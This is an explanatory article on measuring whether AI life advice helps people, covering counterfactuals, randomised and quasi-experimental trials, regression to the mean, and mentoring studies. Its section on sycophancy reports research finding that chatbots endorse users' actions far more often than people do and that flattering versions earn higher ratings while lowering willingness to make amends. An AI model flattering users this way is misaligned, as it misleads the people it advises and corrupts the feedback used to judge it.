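# How to tell whether AI life advice improves people's outcomes

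## What it means for advice to have helped

Life advice is guidance on what a particular person should do, such as whether to accept a job, leave a partner, pay off a debt before saving, or see a doctor about a pain. People have always asked friends, relatives, mentors and paid professionals for it, and many now also ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Advice has helped someone if their life went better than it would have without the advice, but it is very hard to observe how their life would otherwise have gone.

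Advice, unlike general information, has to fit a particular person. Someone who asks how long a standard notice period lasts wants information, but if she asks whether to hand in her notice, a good answer depends on her savings, her health and her other options. Therapy aims to relieve distress or treat a disorder, and tutoring aims to teach a subject. Both may include advice, but an evaluator would judge therapy mainly by the patient's symptoms and tutoring mainly by what the student learned.

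A single conversation can include requests for both advice and information. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) studied how people seek legal help from chatbots. Of the conversations that sought guidance, 62.5% included a request for advice on the user's own rights and options, and 36.6% included a request for information or explanation, often alongside the request for advice.

Estimates of how common life advice is depend on whether a study counts conversations or people, and on how it defines its categories. *How2Everything* (2026) reproduces a 2025 breakdown of ChatGPT use in which requests for specific information made up 18.3% of conversations, tutoring or teaching 10.2%, how-to advice 8.5%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Life advice could fall under several of these categories, but none of them matches it. Surveys, which count people, give much higher figures. *Large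 Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly said they turned to them for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. The survey counts a person who does this even if it is only one in fifty of their conversations, which would add very little to the usage figures.

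### What transcripts can show

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the count that most closely fits the definition used here. Anthropic, which develops Claude, randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. It found 37,657, or about 6% of the conversations that remained after keeping one per user.

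Four domains accounted for 76% of these conversations: health and wellness (27%), professional and career questions (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. The figures describe Claude's users, who are not a representative sample of the public. An AI model sorted the conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand.

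Anthropic used the sample mainly to study sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user too readily. It acknowledged that transcripts don't answer two questions about the guidance's effects: "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?" It proposed follow-up interviews with users, which would show what people did next but not what they would have done if they had never asked.

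### The life not led

Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper, asks a chatbot whether to leave her firm for a job at a smaller one. The chatbot recommends the move and she makes it. She rated her happiness at 6 out of 10 beforehand and rates it at 8 a year later. The two-point increase may not be due to the advice.

Checking that would require knowing what Marta's rating would have been a year later if she had never asked. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the advice. Perhaps she was already leaning towards the job and would have taken it and reached 8 anyway, in which case the advice made no difference. Perhaps she would have stayed, grown steadily more miserable and dropped to 5, in which case the advice raised her rating by three points. Or she might have stayed, got a better manager and reached 9, in which case the advice lowered it by one. All of these possibilities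 fit the rise from 6 to 8 equally well. Marta's gratitude can't show which is right, because she doesn't know what would have happened without the advice either.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE) followed workers through job changes and found that job satisfaction fell before people quit. Job and life satisfaction rose with the new job, then dropped sharply, and life satisfaction returned to its level before the change within a year. A survey in Marta's second month might have measured little more than the effect of novelty.

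Without AI, people would usually get advice from somewhere else. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking other support, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, while some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If Marta would otherwise have asked a shrewd sister, the chatbot helped only if its advice led to a better outcome than her sister's would have. For someone with nobody to ask, a mediocre answer might still be an improvement.

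Comparing Marta with similar people who stayed in their jobs would not reliably show what quitting did for her, because people who have a good offer are more likely to quit. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) followed people who could not decide whether to quit. After six months, those who had quit were 1.9 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10 than those who had not, even after adjusting for recorded traits such as age and income. That difference may partly reflect who chose to quit. Across all the decisions in the study, people who made a change were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married than those who did not, and they surely differed in ways that no survey recorded. Comparing people who use AI advice with people who do not has the same problem.

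### What random assignment adds

To get around this problem, Levitt set up a website for people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. Based on a simulated coin toss, the site advised each person either to make the change or to keep things as they were. It recorded about 22,500 usable tosses in roughly a year, and Levitt surveyed participants two and six months after their toss.

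People were free to ignore the coin, and many did, but chance alone decided who was told "change" and who was told "stay". Before the toss, the two groups differed only by luck, and in groups of thousands those differences mostly average out, in traits nobody thought to measure as well as in age and income. The "stay" group therefore shows what would have happened, on average, to the "change" group if they had been told to stay. Random assignment can't show what would have happened to any one person under the other instruction, but the average is enough to tell whether advice helps people in general.

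A randomised trial of AI advice would usually offer the advice to people chosen at random and leave their decisions to them. Suppose 2,000 people are weighing job offers, and 1,000 of them, picked at random, get free access to an AI adviser. Only 400 of them ever use it, so take-up is 40%. The effect of offering the advice is the difference in outcomes between all 1,000 who were given access and all 1,000 who were not. Dropping the 600 who never used the adviser would bias the comparison, because the 400 users selected themselves and have no matching group among the people who weren't given access.

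Suppose the offer raises average happiness by 0.2 points. If it did nothing for those who ignored it, and nobody in the comparison group used the adviser, the whole difference comes from the 400 users. Dividing 0.2 by the take-up rate of 0.4 gives an effect of 0.5 points per user.

Levitt made the same kind of division. After six months, people whose coin came up "change" were 21.1 percentage points more likely to have made the change than the others, and his estimates imply that they were about 0.1 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10. Dividing 0.1 by 0.211 gives roughly 0.48 points for each person whose decision the coin swayed. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision. The table compares his coin-based estimates with the plain gap in happiness between people who changed and people who did not, with intervals based on his standard errors.

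| Decisions | Gap between changers and non-changers | Extra share who changed when the coin said so | Coin-based effect of changing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, after two months | 0.45 | 24.9 points | 0.04 | −0.23 to 0.31 |
| All, after six months | 0.58 | 21.1 points | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
| Important, after six months | 1.01 | 11.2 points | 2.15 | 0.88 to 3.43 |
| Less important, after six months | 0.19 | 29.5 points | −0.08 | −0.46 to 0.30 |
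| Quitting a job, after six months | 1.89 | 7.0 points | 5.20 | 0.67 to 9.74 |

At two months, the people who had changed something were clearly happier than those who had not, but the estimate based on the coin toss was close to zero, and Levitt could reject the hypothesis that the two figures were the same. Most of that early gap came from differences between the people who chose to change and those who didn't, rather than from the change itself. At six months, the two methods agreed much better.

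The 95% confidence intervals in the last column matter as much as the estimates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. For job quitting, the range runs from 0.67 to 9.74 points, on a scale where the largest possible rise is 9. The data suggest that quitting helped these people but provide almost no information about how much. The coin changed the decision of only about seven in every hundred of them, so the estimate is based on a small group.

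Trials measure outcomes in different units, such as pounds, exam marks and symptom scores. To compare them, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies across people. Levitt reports that his 0.48 points were just over one-fifth of an SD of the change in people's happiness over six months, so one SD was a little over two points. An effect of 0.1 SD would be about 0.2 points, as if one person in five moved up one point on the scale and the other four did not change. A weakness of this unit is that the same gain in pounds is a larger fraction of an SD among people with similar incomes than among people with very different ones.

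Levitt's participants were unusual. They were recruited mostly through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books and were willing to use a coin toss to help decide about a marriage. Only 8,159 surveys came back at six months. The figures above are from his working paper. In the journal version, *Heads or Tails* (2020), he still concludes that people told to change were happier six months later.

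### When chance is not available

Researchers often cannot assign people to groups at random, so they run quasi-experiments, which rely on an accident or rule that sorted people for unrelated reasons. *How Job Changes Affect People's Lives* (Chadi and Hetschko, 2021) used plant closures, which force workers out whether or not they are content in their jobs. In a large German panel survey, workers who had resigned to take a new job reported higher life satisfaction, but the gain shrank within two years. Among workers who changed jobs because their workplace had closed, the study found no significant effect on life satisfaction, and satisfaction with family life fell.

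This need not contradict the coin-toss result. A closure forces out everyone at the plant, including people who were happy there, whereas the coin toss affected people who could have gone either way. Advice, like the coin toss, presumably changes the decisions of people who are undecided, so the average effect of a job change on workers in general is a poor guide to the value of advising Marta to make one.

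### From advice to a better life

For advice to affect an outcome, the adviser must give it, the person must follow it, it must change the person's decision, and the changed decision must change how their life goes. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

The advice itself is the easiest part to study. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, asked a representative sample of people to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave those requests to the model GPT-5.2. The paper then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the advice. It would have moved them towards larger savings buffers and broader investment in diversified share funds. This is useful evidence about the quality of the advice, but the simulation assumes that people follow it.

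A person can also follow advice without changing course. If Marta had already settled on the new job, she would truthfully report that she followed the chatbot's recommendation, even though she would have made the same decision without it. Many people can therefore follow advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, found that 75% of participants reported following a chatbot's advice, but with no lasting gain in well-being over people who had chatted about hobbies.

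An experiment can test directly whether advice changes decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They were randomly assigned to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice 0.89 SD higher in quality than the human advice, a very large difference. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences that could be due to chance. The test statistic implies an interval of roughly −£10 to +£1 for the effect of AI advice compared with no advice, so a moderate fall in giving remains possible. The experiment shows that people can rate advice highly without it detectably changing what they do.

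In other settings, AI advice changes people's decisions a great deal, but the change is a benefit only if the advice is good. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of them strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

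A decision can also change without much consequence. Levitt's coin toss had the most influence on less important questions, such as diets and tattoos, where it shifted behaviour by 29.5 percentage points at six months. He found no measurable gain in happiness from those changes in his working paper, although he reports suggestive evidence of a small one in the journal version.

The average effect of offering advice shrinks at each step between the offer and a changed decision. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 100 people are offered an AI adviser, 60 use it, 45 follow its recommendation, and 15 of those 45 would otherwise have chosen differently. If those 15 each end up one point happier on a ten-point scale and nobody else is affected, the average effect of the offer is 0.15 points, or about 0.07 SD given the spread Levitt found. A trial that recorded only happiness would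 need a great many participants to detect an effect that small, and a null result would not show whether the advice was bad or people ignored good advice.

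## Why ratings, engagement and before-and-after change mislead

Randomised trials that follow people for months are slow and expensive, so organisations usually judge their advice by asking people whether it helped, counting how many come back, or comparing how people are doing before and afterwards. Advice that has no effect can score well on all three measures, and giving worse advice may even raise a chatbot's ratings.

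### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a professor of medicine and social ethics at Harvard, wanted to test whether a friendly adult could keep boys from becoming delinquent. He recruited boys aged 5 to 13 in working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Teachers considered about half of them difficult. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched them into 325 pairs (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The other boy got no special services.

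The counsellors visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, reports that over half of the boys had tutoring, almost half went to summer camp and more than 100 received medical or psychiatric care. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942. They dropped both boys in a pair, which helped keep the two groups comparable.

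The early follow-ups found no benefit (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). By 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, against 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 of the boys with counsellors had been convicted of a serious crime, against 95 of the others. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Joan McCord traced the men again in the late 1970s, about thirty years after the programme ended. About two-thirds of the counselled men said that it had helped them and improved their lives (Ring, 1995, *Is Counselling Useful?*), and most remembered their counsellors fondly. But 42% of the counselled group had at least one outcome that McCord counted as undesirable, compared with 32% of the comparison group. These outcomes were a conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, and a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Treating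 the groups as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference.

McCord first suggested that the programme had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them. She later blamed much of the harm on the summer camps, where boys may have picked up bad habits from one another. But counsellors chose who went to camp, so boys already heading for trouble may have been more likely to go.

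Whether the counselling caused harm is uncertain. Welsh's team searched death records up to 2017 and compared the 235 pairs in which they could trace both men. Men from the counselled group were 1.05 times as likely to have died (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11) and 1.15 times as likely to have died before 40 (0.55 to 2.43). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the follow-up did not confirm McCord's finding of early deaths, but it could not rule that finding out because only 32 men in the whole study had died before 40. The team had not yet re-examined crime and did not re-examine drinking or mental illness. The groups may also have differed slightly from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the comparison boys had a small advantage on 19 of 20 background measures.

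Even if the programme did no harm, none of the four follow-ups found that it had achieved what Cabot hoped. The men who praised it could still have been right that their counsellors were kind and the trips were fun, but they could not see how boys like them had fared without a counsellor. By Ring's count, 181 of the 253 counselled boys had no juvenile criminal record, and any of them might reasonably have thanked his counsellor for that. But 186 of the 253 boys without a counsellor had no juvenile record either.

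### What polls count

Polls about advice ask people to judge what would have happened without it. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) found that 74% of people who had received free, independent advice, mostly on problems such as debt or housing, said it had solved their problem, improved their situation or stopped it getting worse. People can only know that advice stopped a problem getting worse if they know how the problem would have developed otherwise.

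The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults in October 2026. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% used chatbots for personal guidance. Of these, 54% found AI more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% found it equally helpful. This comparison covers people who use AI for advice, so it probably excludes anyone who tried it once, found it useless and gave up. The poll also didn't measure whether the help led to a better decision.

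Polls that ask about harm have the same weakness. In a survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 23% of AI users said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. Some of them might have made the same mistake without a chatbot. Other users may have been harmed without noticing, such as someone whom a chatbot talked out of a medical test that would have found a disease early. An evaluator cannot subtract the 23% from the 54% to get a net benefit, because the two polls asked different people different questions and neither had a comparison group.

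### Judging advice by how it reads

An expert can spot errors in advice that its recipient would miss. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated human reply, and replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters who did not know the source of each reply ranked both models' replies above the top human ones, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

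The study's "expert" raters were teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors, and the paper acknowledges that they may not technically qualify as experts. A bigger problem is that nobody followed the advice. The raters predicted its long-term benefit from a single post and reply, and the study had no outcomes to check their predictions against. They also rated GPT-4o better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, even though they found GPT-4o more sycophantic.

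In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the AI advisers much higher than the human ones, but there was no detectable difference in giving. When advisers suggested an amount to give, the averages were nearly the same, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, offered more facts about the charity and explained its reasoning more often. Those are real merits in an explanation, and they may be why participants found the AI more rational and trustworthy.

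### When people prefer the flatterer

In those examples, high ratings came with little or no measurable benefit. People can also give higher ratings to worse advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and found that, on average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

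The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' reported rate was 48% higher. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human endorsement rate for these posts was therefore zero, while the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time. A relative increase from zero can't be calculated, so averaging the two gaps makes sense only in percentage points.

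Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is argumentative, which makes it a harsh standard of comparison. Cheng's team reports similar results with other human baselines, such as judgements from paid online workers. In Maier's own experiment, too, AI advisers were more likely to affirm what the person wanted to do (87%, compared with 47% of human advisers). Outright challenges were rare from both groups.

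Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not. Afterwards, the participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

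| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged the main character to be at fault. Flattery cut their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the live chats. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

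The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they do not show that anyone's relationship suffered. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, and they do not show what would have happened if people had talked to nobody. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and for them an apology might not have been the better outcome. Even so, if the aim was to help people mend their conflicts, a developer who picked the version with the higher ratings would have picked the worse one. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that users judged both versions equally objective, so asking them about objectivity would not have caught the problem either.

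People do not always choose the adviser who agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that shared their reasons but reached a different decision, while 31% chose one that agreed with them on both. So an evaluator can't correct ratings by subtracting a standard amount for flattery. The size of the bias probably depends on the question, the adviser and whether people are choosing an adviser or have just heard its verdict.

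### Engagement

Companies can also count how often people use a service, without asking them anything. People who keep returning presumably get something out of it, though not necessarily good advice. In Cheng's experiments, the flattering chatbot made people more inclined to come back.

Good advice can also reduce use. Suppose two advisers have 1,000 users each, and every user has one problem. The first settles 800 problems in one conversation each, and the other 200 people come back once, for a total of 1,200 conversations. The second settles 400, so 600 people come back once, for a total of 1,600. The worse adviser therefore gets a third more use. Use can also fall over time while the benefits last, as it did in some trials of AI advice covered later.

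### Why people improve anyway

Comparing people before and after advice measures how they are doing rather than what they think of the adviser, but it can still overstate how much the advice helped. People tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad spells often pass without it.

Suppose everyone's happiness is 4 out of 10 in a third of months, 6 in a third and 8 in a third, in random order. People ask for advice only in months when they are at 4. A month later, they will be evenly split among the three levels, so their average will be 6. On average, they will have gained 2 points even if nobody answered them.

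If the advice adds 0.1 points, a before-and-after study would find a gain of 2.1 points, 21 times the true effect. A randomly chosen comparison group, who also asked in a bad month but got no advice, would gain 2.0 points. Subtracting 2.0 from 2.1 gives the true effect of 0.1 points.

This is regression to the mean: a group selected for extreme scores will usually score closer to the average when measured again. Real bad spells last longer than those in the example, so the rebound is smaller. Its expected size depends on the correlation between the two scores, *r*, which is 1 if the first score predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it doesn't predict it at all. If the scores are equally spread out both times, a group selected for scoring *d* points below average should gain about (1 − *r*) × *d* points. If the average is 7, the group starts at 5 and the correlation is 0.6, the expected gain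 is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points. That is more than five times the 0.15-point effect of the offer in the invented example at the end of the previous section.

The formula would not work for people who are always at 5, because they have no higher usual level to return to. Before-and-after change can also sometimes make advice look worse than it is. People whose debts are growing might be much worse off in six months without help. Good advice could halve the damage, and a before-and-after study would still show them getting worse.

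### The Camden trial

A trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the mistake can be. The Camden Coalition, a health-care organisation, ran a programme for patients with at least two chronic conditions and at least two hospital stays in the past six months. Staff coordinated their care for one to three months after they went home. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 of these patients to either the programme or usual care.

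Among patients in the programme, 62.3% returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of patients who received usual care. After adjustment, the rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme group, with a 95% interval from −5.97 to 7.61, so the programme might have cut readmissions by up to about 6 points. Without a comparison group, it would have seemed far more effective, because the share of its patients with a hospital admission was 38 points lower in the six months after they enrolled than in the six months before.

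The apparent success came from the entry rule. Every patient had been in hospital in the six months before enrolling, so the hospitalization rate started at 100%. About 62% later went back, a drop of 38 points, and the rate dropped by the same amount in the comparison group.

The same thing can happen with how people feel. *Patient Activation, Depressive Symptoms, and Self-Rated Health* describes another trial of care for patients with complex needs. Both groups reported fewer symptoms of depression and better health, and the paper gives regression to the mean as a possible reason. Trials of AI advice have also found that people who followed the advice felt better in both arms.

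### What the easy measures are good for

Ratings, transcripts and usage figures are still worth collecting, because some questions can be answered without a comparison group. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, anyone who knows the law can see the mistake. Complaints are a good way to find such errors, and each problem people reported to Uswitch would be worth investigating. Some faults, such as sycophancy, need to be found by checking the answers directly, since users tend to reward sycophancy.

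Repeated measurements also help keep people safe. If someone's mood drops sharply after several conversations, somebody should check on them whether or not the chatbot caused it. If complaints jump the week after a company updates its model, that is a good reason to inspect the update, even before anyone has measured its effect on people's lives.

In a randomised trial, these measures can help explain the result. Staff in Camden engaged 95% of the patients assigned to them, but *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports that they managed both a home visit and a visit to a doctor's office less than 30% of the time. Many patients had no stable housing or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. The trial therefore shows that the programme as delivered did not reduce readmissions, but not whether a fuller version would have.

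Measuring people before the advice is also useful, as long as there is a comparison group. Maier and colleagues asked people in the two advice groups how much they planned to donate before they talked to anyone. Based on the paper's test statistics, those answers explain about 69% of the variation in final donations that the type of adviser does not. Adjusting for them leaves about 31% of that variation, so a trial comparing the two advisers could reach the same precision with less than a third as many people.

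## What trials of mentoring and student coaching found

Mentoring schemes pair a young person with an adult who agrees to meet them regularly, usually for a year or more. Researchers have evaluated these schemes for decades and followed some participants into their thirties. The results suggest how much personal support can change a life and how hard that change is to measure.

A 2011 meta-analysis of youth mentoring averaged the results of 73 studies, and another meta-analysis followed in 2019. DuBois, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters*, call the evidence encouraging, with improvements in social life, schoolwork and risky behaviour, but give several reasons for caution. Many of the studies did not assign mentors at random. Programmes often combined mentoring with other services, so the results can't show what the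 mentor contributed. Most evaluations covered a fairly small programme in one place, and effects tend to shrink when programmes expand.

An average across randomised and non-randomised studies can mislead. Suppose half the studies compared young people who had found a mentor on their own with others who had not, and estimated an effect of 0.3 SD, while the other half were randomised trials and estimated 0.1 SD. The average would be 0.2 SD, but 0.1 SD would be the better estimate of a mentor's effect. Two large randomised trials of a single programme avoid most of this problem.

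### Big Brothers Big Sisters in the 1990s

Big Brothers Big Sisters is the largest mentoring organisation in the United States. Its main programme matches young people, mostly from low-income, single-parent homes, with adult volunteers. *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026), a review by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder that also paid for the second trial, reports that a pair typically meets two to four times a month for at least a year. The programme costs about $4,000 to $6,000 per young person. The pair might cook, study or play sports, and the organisation encourages mentors to be a friend rather than try to change the young person's behaviour. The trials therefore test a long friendship that may include advice, which is much more than advice alone.

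The first trial enrolled 1,138 people aged 10 to 16 who applied to eight agencies between October 1991 and February 1993. The agencies immediately started looking for mentors for a randomly chosen half and put the other half on an 18-month waiting list. They found mentors for 78% of the first group. Most of those left without a mentor were boys, because too few men volunteered.

After 18 months, 6% of the young people offered a mentor had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12% of those on the waiting list. The mentored group reported hitting someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 times for the waiting list. Those offered a mentor were also less likely to have started drinking (19% against 27%) and had slightly better school grades (an average of 2.71 against 2.63), but these two differences fell just short of statistical significance. The groups did not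 differ significantly in stealing, fighting, smoking or time spent on homework.

The trial measured 48 outcomes, and eight were significantly better in the group offered mentors. If mentoring had no effect, about 5% of the tests, or two or three, would be significant by chance, and only about half of those would favour mentoring. Eight is well above that, so some of the benefits are probably real. But related outcomes tend to be significant together, which makes the count weaker evidence than it seems, and we can't tell from the count which of the eight benefits are real. The young people also reported on themselves, so those with mentors may have described their behaviour more favourably out of gratitude.

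### The same participants as adults

Bell and Petkova (2023), in *Long-Term Impacts of Mentoring for Disadvantaged Youth*, measured college enrollment with tax records, which don't depend on how grateful participants feel. They used names and dates of birth to find 883 of the 959 participants who had completed the original follow-up. US colleges file a tax form for their students, so the records show who had ever enrolled. In the group offered mentors, 61% had enrolled, compared with 51% of the waiting-list group. The group sizes imply a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 percentage points for the difference. The forms only go back to 1999, when the participants were between 16 and 24, and they do not show who graduated.

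The trial revealed much less about pay. In February 2023, Bell and Petkova described their earnings estimates as imprecise and claimed no gain. Eight months later, *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors* (Bell and Petkova, 2023) again found no significant difference in the trial but could not rule out a gain as large as 18%, or about $2,800 a year on participants' average earnings of about $15,600 between the ages of 25 and 30. A real benefit might also have gone undetected. If going to college raised a person's earnings by 20%, sending an extra 10% of the group to college would raise the group's average by about 2%, which a trial of this size has almost no chance of detecting.

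The later version nevertheless reports a 19% rise in earnings. This figure comes from the records of the organisation's Boston office, which Bell and Petkova used to compare applicants who got a mentor with applicants who never did. Staff made the matches by judgement rather than at random, and a boy who was easy to match, or whose family kept chasing the agency, might have earned more even without a mentor.

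Bell and Petkova checked the Boston method by showing that it reproduces the trial's effect on college attendance. This is a reasonable test, since determined families would probably have raised attendance too. But the trial's estimate is uncertain by several percentage points in each direction, so the results could match even if the Boston method were considerably biased. The Boston earnings are also for ages 20 to 25, not 25 to 30. Arnold Ventures, which draws on a 2024 version of the paper, still lists no significant effect on earnings in the trial. The randomised evidence supports the claim that mentors got more young people into college, but it doesn't establish whether they affected those young people's pay.

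The estimated effect of having a mentor depends on how long a match must last to count. Dividing the 10-point effect on college by the 78% take-up rate gives about 13 points for each person matched. But many matches were short, and agencies could match the waiting-list group once the 18 months were over. In a later phone survey that reached 296 of the participants, 56.7% of the group offered mentors had been in a match lasting a year or more, compared with 8.5% of the waiting-list group. Dividing the 10-point effect by that 48-point gap gives 21 points for each long match, which is correct only if shorter matches had no effect.

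### The trial that began in 2018

DuBois and colleagues ran a second trial at 17 agencies, with young people aged 10 and over who joined between February 2018 and February 2020. Three in four could have a mentor as soon as the agency found one, and the rest had to wait four years. The analysis covers 1,353 people, 1,011 of them in the group offered mentors. Agencies found a mentor for 68% of that group, and the first match had lasted 22.5 months on average by the four-year follow-up.

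The team registered its main outcomes before the trial, although it later split one delinquency measure into two and dropped three of its questions. The table shows the results after four years. The last column shows each difference divided by the comparison group's standard deviation.

| Outcome | Who reported it | Comparison group | Offered a mentor | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent behaviour, past 2.5 years | Young people and parents | 43.0% | 29.6% | −0.27 |
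| Property offences, past 2.5 years | Young people and parents | 34.1% | 26.4% | −0.16 |
| Regular substance use, past 6 months | Young people | 31.4% | 18.2% | −0.28 |
| Any arrest, past 4 years | Official records | 13.4% | 9.4% | −0.12 |

The differences in violence and substance use remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, but the difference in property offences did not. The difference in arrests was not significant even before the correction.

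The arrest records are reasonably consistent with the young people's own reports of better behaviour, but also with the programme having no effect on arrests. The arrest rate was 30% lower in relative terms among those with mentors, compared with relative reductions of 31% in self-reported violence and 23% in self-reported property offences. The arrest estimate is imprecise because arrests are rarer than fights and the team obtained records for only 73% of participants. Treating the people with records as two simple samples gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 1.

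The interim results were quite different. At 18 months, before the official records had arrived, young people and parents reported significantly fewer arrests in the group offered mentors, but there was no clear effect on violence or property offences. These results alone would have suggested that the programme's main success was reducing arrests.

Missing surveys are another worry. At four years, the team had a survey from 75% of the families offered a mentor and 84.5% of the comparison families, who received an extra $50. In the comparison group, 57% of the young people who went missing had a report of recent violence at the start, compared with 34% of those who stayed. In the group offered mentors, the two figures were similar. The young people who stayed in the comparison group were therefore a little better behaved than the full group, which would make the programme look worse.

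Nobody knows how the missing youths behaved later, but missing answers alone probably don't explain the difference in violence. For a rough calculation, suppose the rates in the table hold for everyone who answered, and the missing comparison youths were like the rest of their group. For the difference to disappear, 83% of the missing youths in the mentoring group would have to have been violent, about double their rate at the start. Gratitude could still explain the difference, because it would affect the answers of the youths who stayed. DuBois also chairs the research committee of Big Brothers Big Sisters, which is another reason to want a clear result from records.

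In the survey, young people offered a mentor also reported higher life satisfaction and fewer symptoms of depression, and 16.6% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 28.4% of the comparison group. Nineteen other secondary outcomes showed no clear difference.

### Practical help through schools

Mentoring also seems to help children outside the United States. Bell and Petkova cite experiments in Germany by Kosse, Falk and colleagues, which suggest that assigned mentors can make children more helpful towards others and influence their schooling decisions. It is not yet clear whether those children will do better as adults.

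Communities In Schools, a US programme, adds much more practical help. It places coordinators in high-poverty schools to meet struggling students and arrange what they need, such as tutoring, food, clothes, transport or counselling. The typical student with individual support has 29 meetings a year. *When Resources Meet Relationships* (Goldman and Gracie, 2025) compared Texas schools that adopted the programme with similar schools that never did. Goldman, Gracie and Porter released a further version of the paper in September 2026.

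Goldman and Gracie used elementary-school records to predict which students would be likely to get individual support. They then compared the quarter of students with the highest predicted chance between the two sets of schools. Comparing students who saw the coordinator with students who did not would have been misleading, because a student may be sent to the coordinator just after a parental divorce that also lowers their marks.

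For these high-risk students, three years in a school with a coordinator raised maths scores by 0.18 standard deviations and high-school graduation by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 6). College attendance rose by 2.9 percentage points, but this increase could be due to chance. In schools outside Texas, former students earned about $1,140 more a year at age 27, though high-risk students could not be separated from others in the data.

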